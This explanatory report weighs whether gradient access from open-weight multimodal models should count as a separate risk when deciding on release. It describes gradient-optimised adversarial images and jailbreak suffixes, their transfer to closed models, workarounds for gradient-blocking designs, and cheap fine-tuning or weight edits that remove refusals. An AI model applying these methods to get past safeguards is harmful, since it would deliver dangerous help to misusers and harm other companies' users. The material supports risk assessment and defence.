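# Gradient access and the decision to release open-weight multimodal models

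## Open weights, gradients and the ways a model can be attacked

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Users can study it, adapt it, build products on it and keep using it for as long as they like. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the files back.

Anyone who holds a model's weights also has gradient access, which means they can compute how a small change to an input would change the model's output. A program can then use those calculations to search for inputs that make the model fail. This matters most for multimodal models, which take images or audio as well as text, because a program can adjust a picture by tiny amounts but can't do the same to a sentence. Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether developers should treat gradient access as a separate risk when they decide what to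 release.

### What a download contains

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December 2026. The model accepts text, images and video. Its licence lets anyone download it, modify it and use it commercially, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

A user who downloads an open-weight model gets mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, counts 35 billion parameters in the main model and another 20.5 billion in a lookup table that holds learned information about short runs of text. A separate module of about 2 billion parameters drafts several tokens ahead, where a token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. The model's page on Hugging Face, a website where developers post such files,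 lists the total as 57 billion. Free software can load the numbers into a working model with a few lines of code.

Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle at this size. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from a maker of tools for running and training open models, lists a lightly compressed version at 62.3 gigabytes. A heavily compressed one runs in about 18 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single good graphics card. Those figures are for running the model, and computing gradients takes more memory because the program has to keep the intermediate results of every layer.

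Few people can afford to compute the gradients of the largest open-weight models, although anyone may do so. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates the release of a model from practical access to it, and estimates that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B needs at least $200,000 of graphics processors just to run.

Alibaba also sells hosted access to the model whose weights it gives away. A post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026), lists prices of $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.36 per million output tokens. Customers of that service can send inputs and read the model's answers, but they have no access to the weights.

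### How an image reaches the language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one. The developer takes a pretrained language model and a pretrained vision encoder and trains a connecting piece between them. The vision encoder turns an image into numbers, and the connecting piece converts those numbers into the format the language model uses for tokens.

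*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes a set-up small enough to follow by hand. The program resizes and crops each image to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the image has 150,528 values. The program then cuts the image into a grid of 256 square patches, 14 pixels on a side, with 588 values each. An encoder with about 0.4 billion parameters processes the patches together and produces 256 lists of numbers. A final multiplication converts each list to the length that the language model expects, and the resulting lists are called visual tokens.

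From there, the language model treats the visual tokens much as it treats words. In Qwen2.5-VL, an older Alibaba model, they enter the input "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.

Designs differ in the details:

- Google's Gemma 3 takes a larger picture, 896 pixels on a side, and cuts it into 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring patches together until 256 visual tokens remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).
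- Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. It also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, as the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains.
- Gemma 4 has no separate encoder at all, and passes each patch to the language model after a single multiplication.

Qwen4-35B-A3B does have a vision encoder, according to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, an entry in a software directory.

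All of these designs compute the answer from the pixels through an unbroken series of arithmetic operations, and gradient attacks on images depend on this. A slightly redder pixel, for example, gives slightly different visual tokens, which give slightly different probabilities for the next word.

### The gradient and its two uses

A gradient is a list of numbers that measure how a small change in each input value, or in each weight, would change the model's output. To compute one, the output must first be reduced to a single number. This is usually a loss, written L, which is low when the model gives a high probability to some chosen output t and high when it does not. For the 224-pixel image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has 150,528 entries, one for each pixel value.

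Backpropagation computes the gradient. The program runs the model forwards and stores each layer's output, then works backwards from the loss, multiplying by each layer's sensitivity in turn. One backward pass yields every entry of the gradient and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

Developers need gradients to train the model. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team first trained only the part connecting the encoder to the language model, then trained all three together, so gradients had to flow from the answer back into the encoder. An attacker with the weights can repeat this calculation and extend it one step further, to the pixels.

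One use of the gradient is to change the weights. A program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over many examples, which changes the model's behaviour. Doing this to a finished model is called fine-tuning. It now takes little skill. Qwen's page on Hugging Face has a prompt that a user can paste into a coding agent, which then fine-tunes the model on any data the user chooses.

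The other use leaves the weights alone and changes the input. In its general form the attacker's problem is:

> minimise L(x + d, t) over all changes d, with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i

Here x is the original image, d is the change, and e is the most that any pixel value may change. If e is small enough, the picture looks the same to a person. The result is an adversarial image, one altered by optimisation so that a model misreads it or misbehaves.

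*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, starts from the reverse problem. The attacker maximises the loss on the correct label, so any wrong label counts as a success. Forcing one particular output is a stricter goal than causing any error, so a reader comparing success rates has to check which of the two a study measured.

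Fine-tuning changes only the attacker's own copy of the model, but an adversarial image is a file that the attacker can send to a system someone else runs. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether the image still works on that system.

### A toy example

A simple model shows why the gradient helps so much. Suppose the model multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and that each weight is either 0.001 or -0.001. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by at most e = 8/255 (about 0.031), which is 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

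For this model the gradient of the score is just the list of weights. To raise the score, the attacker moves each pixel value up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every one of the changes then helps:

> shift = 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

Now suppose that the attacker has no gradient and flips a coin for each pixel value to decide whether it goes up or down. About half the changes raise the score, about half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The typical size of what is left over grows only with the square root of the number of values:

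> typical shift = √150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

The coin flips change the picture by exactly as much as following the gradient does, but their effect is about 388 times smaller. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and that answer starts with a probability of 1%, the gradient's shift of 4.7 raises the probability to about 53%. A typical set of coin flips that happens to help raises it to about 1.01%. Repeated attempts hardly help, because only one pattern of flips out of 2 to the power 150,528 matches the gradient everywhere.

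The advantage grows with image size. Gemma 3's images have about 2.4 million values, and the same calculation gives a ratio of roughly 1,550.

The toy example favors the attacker because its ratio of 388 is the maximum for an image of this size and holds only when all the weights are equally large. If only a thousand pixel values carried any weight, the ratio would fall to about 32.

Real models are also curved, unlike the toy, so the gradient is accurate only close to the image where the program computed it. An attacker can deal with this by taking a small step, computing the gradient again and repeating. Wang and colleagues measured the difference on a standard image classifier, using 1,000 pictures and a limit of 16/255. One large step along the gradient fooled the classifier 49.2% of the time. Ten small steps, with a fresh gradient each time, fooled it 99.6% of the time, though the resulting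 pictures fooled classifiers of other designs far less often.

### Why text is harder to optimise

Under the limit in the toy example, a pixel can take up to 17 values (the original and eight on either side), which is close enough to continuous for the method to work. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because each token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary and there is nothing halfway between two entries.

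A program can still compute a gradient for a text token's embedding, but following it usually leads to a point that matches no token. The search then has to jump to a real token, and the gradient is a poor predictor of the jump's effect because it describes only very small changes. The attacker also has less to adjust, since a prompt may contain only a few dozen tokens, while a modest image has 150,528 values.

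Carlini and colleagues tested two published methods that use full access to the weights to attack text models. Each method could change up to 30 tokens to make the model produce a chosen piece of toxic text. The better method succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an old model without safety training, but at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model with safety training.

Carlini and colleagues argue that this is mostly a sign of weak attacks rather than effective safety training. In test cases where they knew from brute force that a working input existed, the same methods still failed to find it. Using images, they could make the open vision-language models of 2023 produce harmful output that the models would not normally give. They conjectured that better text searches might one day give the same degree of control. The gap between images and text therefore partly reflects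 the search methods of the time, and its size can change, even though pixels will remain nearly continuous and tokens will not.

### Searching without gradients, and attacking by hand

An optimisation attack is any attack found by automated search. In a gradient attack, the search uses gradients to choose each change to the input. Other searches need only the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues distinguish searches that use the model's output scores from those that use only its final decision.

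Gradient access saves an attacker effort and lets the work go unobserved. In the toy model, an attacker who can see the score but not the weights could change one pixel value slightly, record the new score, restore the value and repeat for the next. Learning every weight this way would take 150,529 queries, including one for the unaltered picture. An attacker who has the weights can get the same list from a single backward pass. Practical searches need far fewer queries because they only estimate a rough direction, but each query still goes to a system that someone else operates. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the operator of a hosted model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests and block users, whereas nobody can monitor a copy running on private hardware.

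A person writes or designs a hand-made attack by trial and error, without a search program. Most early jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give harmful help it was trained to refuse, were made this way. Carlini and colleagues describe one used on ChatGPT, in which the user posed as a researcher and asked for examples of what a language model ought not to say. A reader can see at once how that trick works, but the output of an optimisation attack often means nothing to a person, and in an image it may look like faint noise or be invisible.

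These differences complicate comparisons between the methods, as do the studies' different definitions of success. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition. Wang and colleagues count a wrong label as a success, while Carlini and colleagues count any output containing a chosen toxic word, which is a much weaker result than usable help with a crime.

### Three levels of access and four targets

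Researchers classify attacks by how much of the target model the attacker can see. In a white-box attack the attacker has the target's weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Many papers use only these two categories, but open-weight releases create a common intermediate case, the grey-box attack, in which the attacker has the weights of a model closely related to the target. An attacker without the target's weights can prepare an attack on an open model, called the surrogate, and then try it on the target. An attack's success on a model it was not prepared for is called transfer.

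Publishing a model's weights changes the attacker's position differently for four kinds of target.

A user who runs their own copy of the model can mount a full white-box attack, with no operator to block it. This attacker wants the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. They could also fine-tune the model, which raises the question of what an adversarial image would add.

**Products built on the same weights.** A business may run the released model unchanged, in which case an attacker who downloads the model has the product's exact weights, though not necessarily its filters or instructions. The business may also adapt the model first. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), for example, takes two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, removes the part that produces text and retrains the rest as a search tool for text, images and video. The attacker then has the model from which the target was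 adapted, which is a grey-box position. The victim is often someone other than the person typing. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user from a malicious third party, who plants an input where an honest user's system will pick it up, such as in an email that an assistant reads.

**The developer's closed models of the same family.** According to TrustList, Alibaba's Qwen4 family began with Qwen4-Max, which the company has kept closed. The open model is an obvious surrogate for attacking it, but outsiders can only guess how similar the two are. Even vision encoders can differ within a family. The two smallest Qwen3-VL models use a smaller one than the others.

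**Unrelated closed models.** An attack on another company's closed model is black-box and depends wholly on transfer. The models may still be more closely related than they appear. Qwen3-VL's encoder started from the published weights of SigLIP 2, and Gemma 3 uses SigLIP, an earlier encoder in the same line, so models from rival companies can have related encoders. Developers of closed models seldom reveal enough for an outsider to check whether theirs do.

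### From closed to fully open

A developer can choose how much access to give to a model. It can keep the model entirely in-house, or offer it through a chat website or an interface that lets other programs send requests. That interface may return only text, or it may also provide output scores and a fine-tuning service. Under structured access, the developer gives approved researchers deeper access through controlled channels, possibly including gradients, without handing over the weights. It can also share the weights with selected partners, publish them for anyone to download, or publish the training data and code as well. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, using evidence from each step to inform the next. Publishing the weights gives everyone gradient access, which the developer cannot later withdraw.

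## The case for counting gradient access as a separate risk

Before a release, developers mostly test a model's safety by having people try to make it misbehave or by asking it questions that people wrote. Those who want to count gradient access as a separate risk object to this approach for three reasons. A model that resists people may still fail against a program that uses gradients to search for attacks. Someone may first find a successful attack after the release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. The attack may also harm users of another company's model, which the developer had no reason to test.

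A person can accept all three points and still favour publishing the weights. The claim is only that the developer should test for this risk and take it into account when deciding whether to release the model.

### Resisting people and resisting a search

The argument goes back to June 2023, when Carlini and colleagues asked whether models with safety training stay harmless when given optimised inputs. In test cases known to have a working input, the better of their text search methods found one only 11% of the time, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens.

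In the image attack, a program started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the model was likely to begin its answer with a chosen piece of toxic text. The program only had to target the opening words, because a model that starts a harmful answer tends to continue it. The attack succeeded every time on LLaMA Adapter, LLaVA and two versions of Mini GPT-4, all open models of that year. It needed only small changes to the starting image, although the program did not strictly limit their size.

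Mini GPT-4 uses Vicuna, with its weights unchanged, as its language model. The text searches had mostly failed against Vicuna, so a developer who tested only text before deciding on release would have thought it fairly robust. That developer would have been badly wrong about the same model with a vision encoder attached.

The harm in these tests was mild. One attacked model explained how to get away with murder, but its advice was poor. Carlini and colleagues suspected that a more capable model would give better advice. Open-weight models have since become far more capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's August 2025 tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological knowledge that could aid misuse.

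About a month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described the kind of better text search that Carlini and colleagues had conjectured. The search adds a suffix of tokens to a harmful request. It uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best, so the gradient's poor predictions about whole tokens matter less. On the smaller version of Vicuna, the search got harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests.

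Zou and colleagues concluded from this that safety training mostly prepares a model for people who try to trick it by hand. They suspected that faster and more effective automated attacks would defeat many existing safeguards.

### Attacks found after the release

Vicuna's history also illustrates the second complaint. Its developers released the model in March 2023. In June, the best text search that Carlini and colleagues tried succeeded at most 8% of the time. In July, Zou and colleagues reported an attack that succeeded 99% of the time. The two studies define success differently, so the real improvement was smaller than the difference between these figures. Still, the weights were the same in both months, and only the attack had improved.

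The operator of a hosted model can respond to a newly disclosed attack within hours. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the companies could block the particular suffixes, though nobody knew how to block all such attacks.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and a good correction may not exist. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on fully transparent language models and finds no inexpensive, reliable repair. Light retraining is not robust, and nobody can enforce an output filter on a copy that someone else runs. A robust fix would probably require training the model again.

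This risk falls on honest operators who keep running an old version, and on their users. Misusers with their own copy hardly need a new attack because they can cheaply remove the safeguards, as Zingg and colleagues also point out.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly warns that jailbreak findings are especially risky to disclose when the attacks transfer between models or work on open-weight models that nobody can patch centrally.

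### Harm to other companies' users

Zou and colleagues prepared their suffixes on Vicuna and a second family of open models, then tested them on closed models using 388 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests each closed model tried to fulfil.

| Closed model | Plain request | With a stock phrase written by a person | Best of three optimised suffixes | Any suffix works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
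| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that people can attack even a very large closed model by studying smaller models that are free to download.

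The table is good evidence that attacks can transfer, but it doesn't show that gradient-based attacks work better than human-written ones. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which Zou and colleagues thought might explain the high success rates against the two OpenAI models. The attacks almost never worked on Claude 2, although a filter in its chat interface may have helped block them. The human comparison is also weak because it uses one stock phrase, not the work of a skilled attacker. When one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed against GPT-3.5, nearly all of those requests succeeded.

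If attacks transfer, a developer's own tests will miss part of the harm, because they cover only its own model. A transferred attack harms a rival and the rival's customers. A company has little commercial reason to look for such harm, which is the main argument for making a check for it part of the release process.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists the risk from gradient access separately. The catalogue is meant to help people write standards and codes of practice, including those under the European Union's AI Act. It defines a risk source as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Attacks that transfer from open to closed models have their own entry, separate from jailbreaks in general and jailbreaks of multimodal models. The entry notes that these attacks sometimes work despite the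 closed provider's defences. Another entry covers the developer's inability to withdraw published weights.

Gipiškis and colleagues designed the catalogue as a checklist to help safety teams avoid overlooking risks. They say explicitly that the risks are not all equally important, and they leave the weighing to users. Their entry supports counting open-to-closed transfer separately, but it doesn't show how much weight a developer should give it.

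More recent publications make the same point more cautiously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models that would be harder to find through the closed models alone. Zingg and colleagues conclude that open weights in particular can raise the success rate of attacks. They add that defenders can use the same access to improve a model, but that the lack of a good way to patch it limits the benefit for now. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes open-weight models as having a larger attack surface than closed ones and less-studied defences.

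### The dispute over open release in 2023

In *Researchers find a way to easily bypass guardrails on OpenAI's ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) asked Fredrikson and his colleague Zico Kolter whether their work on transferable suffixes meant that powerful models should stay closed, and both firmly said no. They would never have found the weakness without open models to study. Kolter argued that if every model were closed, governments and well-funded criminals could still build their own and search for attacks, while independent academics could no longer work on defences.

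Kahn disagreed and called the findings "a serious blow to open-source A.I." He asked what business would build a product on a model with known weaknesses that anyone could exploit. In his 2023 blog post *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier worried that people would use the result against open source. He thought this "a terrible argument", because inspecting open systems teaches people how to harden closed ones. The dispute was sharper because Meta had just drawn criticism for releasing its own models openly, as Metz reported.

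Kolter and Fredrikson were addressing whether open release should continue at all. A developer could agree with them completely and still run a gradient attack on its next model before publishing it. Their case for open models depends on somebody doing that work. However, as Kolter pointed out, a well-funded attacker has other ways to get gradients, which limits what holding back a single model can achieve.

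### Designs that seem to block gradients

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a design that gives an attacker no useful gradient. Chameleon, an open model from Meta, appears to have such a design. It turns an image into 1,024 lists of numbers and then replaces each list with an entry from a fixed vocabulary, so images become discrete tokens, much like words. The gradient can't pass through the replacement step.

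Researchers had met this kind of protection before in image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of them said to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, whether by adding a step with no gradient, adding randomness, or making the calculation so deep that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew too large to use. The classifiers behind these defences were still easy to fool once an attacker had a usable substitute for the gradient. For a step with no gradient, the attacker can run the real model forwards, then replace that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

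In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) built on this idea to attack Chameleon. They trained a small network, called a shortcut, to imitate the step that picks the tokens. Without an attack, Chameleon gave harmful answers to 2.5% of 80 test requests. A single image, optimised on other requests, raised the rate to 72.5%. Text suffixes prepared in the same way reached 50% at most.

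The 72.5% figure overstates the danger to other people's systems. Rando and colleagues tried two kinds of shortcut. In a separate test with one image per request, images made with either kind succeeded about 70% of the time while the shortcut was still part of the model. They then removed the shortcut, as an attacker would have to when targeting someone else's unmodified copy. Success fell to 0% for the kind that had produced the 72.5% result and to 47.5% for the other. The images did not transfer to other models. Discrete tokens therefore made the attack harder and narrower but did not eliminate the weakness.

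Two other results in the study bear on a release decision. A defence that adjusts the model's internal processing, trained only on text attacks, cut every image's success rate to 10% or less, but it often made the model produce gibberish. An attacker who switched off refusals inside the model, without using an image, reached a success rate of 81.3%, so someone who only wants to misuse their own copy would do better with this method than with an image.

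### What a developer would do differently

The first change would be white-box testing before release. The developer's testers would optimise images against the final weights, as an attacker will. If an attack failed, they would also have to check that the model was actually robust. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that it isn't, such as random changes that fool the model when gradient attacks can't. The testers would then try the images that worked on the developer's closed models and, by agreement, on those of other companies.

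*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) already calls for audits with full access to the weights, because ordinary tests show only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. But it focuses on people who modify the model, so a developer could follow that advice without ever testing the model on an adversarial image.

A company that sells a closed model and gives away an open one could also use a different vision encoder in each. If both models share an encoder, an attacker who downloads the open model has an exact copy of the closed product's first stage. But a second encoder costs money to train, and it protects only the company's own product.

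The third option is to delay releasing the weights. Gipiškis and colleagues describe the developer offering hosted access first, doing more safety training if necessary and publishing the weights later. The extra time would also let the developer warn other companies about attacks that transfer. But waiting helps only if someone finds a fix in the meantime. Kolter told Kahn in 2023 that attacks on image classifiers were more than six years old, and that there was no reliable defence that didn't make the classifiers worse.

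### Which premises are open to test

Publishing weights is inherently irreversible, and how much a developer owes to the users of other companies' products is a question of values. The rest of the case depends on empirical claims.

One argument for counting gradient access as a separate risk is that optimisation succeeds where people fail. A fair test of this claim would give skilled people and a search program the same model, the same harmful requests and the same budget. But Carlini and colleagues mostly compared one program with another, and Zou and colleagues used a weak human baseline.

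The case also assumes that attacks prepared on an open model work on current closed ones. Results so far range from an 86.6% success rate for text suffixes on GPT-3.5 to no transfer between models for the Chameleon images, so a developer can't assume either outcome for a new release.

The case also assumes that businesses keep running old versions after a correction comes out, which a survey of deployed products could check. Finally, it assumes that the new release gives attackers something they lacked. If an older open model works just as well for preparing the attack, withholding the new one doesn't protect anyone from transferred attacks. Researchers can test this by preparing the same attack on both models and comparing how often each resulting attack works on the closed target.

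## The case that fine-tuning already sets the worst case

Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model on their own computer does not need an adversarial image. They can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing and then ask in plain words. On this view, a developer should assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, so before release it should remove them from its own copy and measure how much harm that version could do. If that version is safe enough to publish, an image that only turns off refusals adds no danger on the attacker's own copy.

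The logic fits in one line. Let w be the released weights, u a change to them, x an input, and H the harmful help that the attacker gets:

> max over x of H(w, x) ≤ max over u and x of H(w + u, x)

The left side is the most an attacker can get by changing only the input, and the right side is the most they can get by changing both the input and the weights. The right side can't be smaller, because the attacker can leave the weights alone.

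Testers never find the true maximum, though, because they fine-tune the model in only a few ways and record the best score. Their test covers image attacks only if the fine-tuned model helps an attacker at least as much as the original would with the best possible image. It probably does, because an image can stop a model from refusing but can teach it almost no biology. On Chameleon, switching off refusals inside the model worked better than the best image.

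Some release policies adopt this reasoning, as does the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The framework tells developers to judge a closed model as they deploy it, but an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.

### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

OpenAI applied this argument in August 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but Wallace and colleagues objected that determined attackers would not use that version.

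They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar compute budget, who could not build such a model from scratch. Stating these assumptions is useful because developers routinely leave them implicit, a problem that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out.

The team first used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a program rewards the desired ones. Here the program rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

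One biology test asks for long written answers about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, but the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released model would have missed this capability.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against OpenAI's closed o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
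| Practical biological knowledge | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers on biological threats | Worse | Within noise of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
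| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* instead puts gpt-oss-120b slightly behind o3 on the test in the first row, perhaps because the two figures are for different versions of the model.

Fine-tuning barely improved the hacking scores. The original model had never refused those tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

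OpenAI published the weights after its internal safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's "High" risk level (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the rival open models. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from those models, which makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was. On the other hand, their training dataset was small, and an attacker who added back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have got more from gpt-oss. The results also cover the models of August 2025, so a developer releasing a model now would have to repeat the work.

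Few developers have reported testing how their models behave after malicious fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, checked the documentation of ten heavily downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation, and found that only OpenAI had reported such a test. Google's Gemma 3, which takes images, was among the other nine. Some of the other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

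### How little it takes to remove refusals

OpenAI assumed a well-funded attacker because it wanted to add dangerous skills to a model. Removing refusals is much cheaper. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) cites two earlier results. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ten harmful training examples could be enough to remove refusals, and Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200.

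Attackers may not even need to train the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a small, direct edit to the weights, calculated without gradients. On a set of harmful requests, the edit cut refusals from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo model and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model.

An ordinary misuser can download a model that someone else has already altered. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

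### Attempts to make safeguards last

The argument depends on fine-tuning being easy. If a developer could build a model that resisted fine-tuning, an adversarial image might become the easier way to misuse it, even for someone with their own copy. Developers have tried two main approaches to building such a model.

Developers can use tamper-resistant training on a finished model to make later attempts to fine-tune it for harm fail or take much longer. Papers that propose these defences often report that the defences withstand thousands of harmful examples or more. But when other researchers test them, the best last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

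The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, writes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo current safeguards in minutes.

One problem is that defenders choose their own tests. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of nine attacks, run on 21 open-weight models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that two well-known defences, TAR and SEAM, assume an attacker must fine-tune the model to get harmful help, and that nobody had previously tested them against known attacks that use no gradients.

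A defence that survived thousands of fine-tuning steps might still not deter anyone, because Casper and colleagues point out that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also note that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, although merging, pruning or compressing a model can also make it less safe. A fine-tuning test may therefore miss the worst case.

A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This should last longer than refusals, because an attacker who removes the refusals, or bypasses them with an adversarial image, would still get little dangerous information from the model.

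The best-known test of filtering training data is Deep Ignorance, a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The institute reports that filtering was more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. The filter used less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

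Filtering has failed elsewhere. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, however. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole scientific fields and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. A filtered model can also still use a dangerous document if someone gives it one, which matters more now that models search the web.

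Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenge the Deep Ignorance result itself. Their point is that two copies of a model can give identical answers and yet learn at very different speeds. Suppose that a model's output depends only on the product of two weights, a and b. One step of fine-tuning changes the product by about:

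> change in ab ≈ −s × (a² + b²) × L′

Here s is the step size and L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. If a and b are both 1, the bracket equals 2. If a is 4 and b is 1/4, the product is still 1, so the model behaves exactly as before, but the bracket equals about 16, so the second copy learns about eight times as fast.

Rosati and colleagues applied a rescaling of this kind to the 6.9-billion-parameter Deep Ignorance models. They then fine-tuned each version on hazardous biology questions for 293 steps, with three runs per version.

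| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, then rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Their figures don't fully support their conclusion that filtering may offer little or no resistance once an attacker allows for rescaling. The filtered model caught up completely on the training questions, but a model can do well on those by memorising answers. On new questions, the gap narrowed from 14.7 points to 6.0, and with three runs it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is real. Filtering still looks like the best available defence, but the size of its advantage is now in doubt.

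### Whether text fine-tuning removes refusals of images and audio

OpenAI's study doesn't show whether this holds for multimodal models, because gpt-oss takes only text. But most vision-language models process visual tokens much as they process words, so a change that stops them from refusing text requests should also affect how they respond to images.

The evidence is thin and mostly indirect. *Compositional Unalignment* (November 2026) cites only one study that removed safety training from vision-language models, and that study fine-tuned on images rather than on text alone.

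Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, examined the internals of ten vision-language models. Using harmful text requests, they found between 48 and 130 neurons (individual values inside the network) per model that helped produce refusals. Disabling those neurons reduced the average refusal rate for harmful text requests from about 92% to 49%. When the text was neutral and only the image was harmful, the rate fell from about 65% to 46%.

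So the change carried over only partly from text to images. A search for neurons specific to harmful images found at most nine in any model, and disabling them had no consistent effect. Li and colleagues infer that refusals of images depend on signals spread more widely through the network. But fine-tuning can change far more than a hundred neurons, so it might well remove the refusals that remained.

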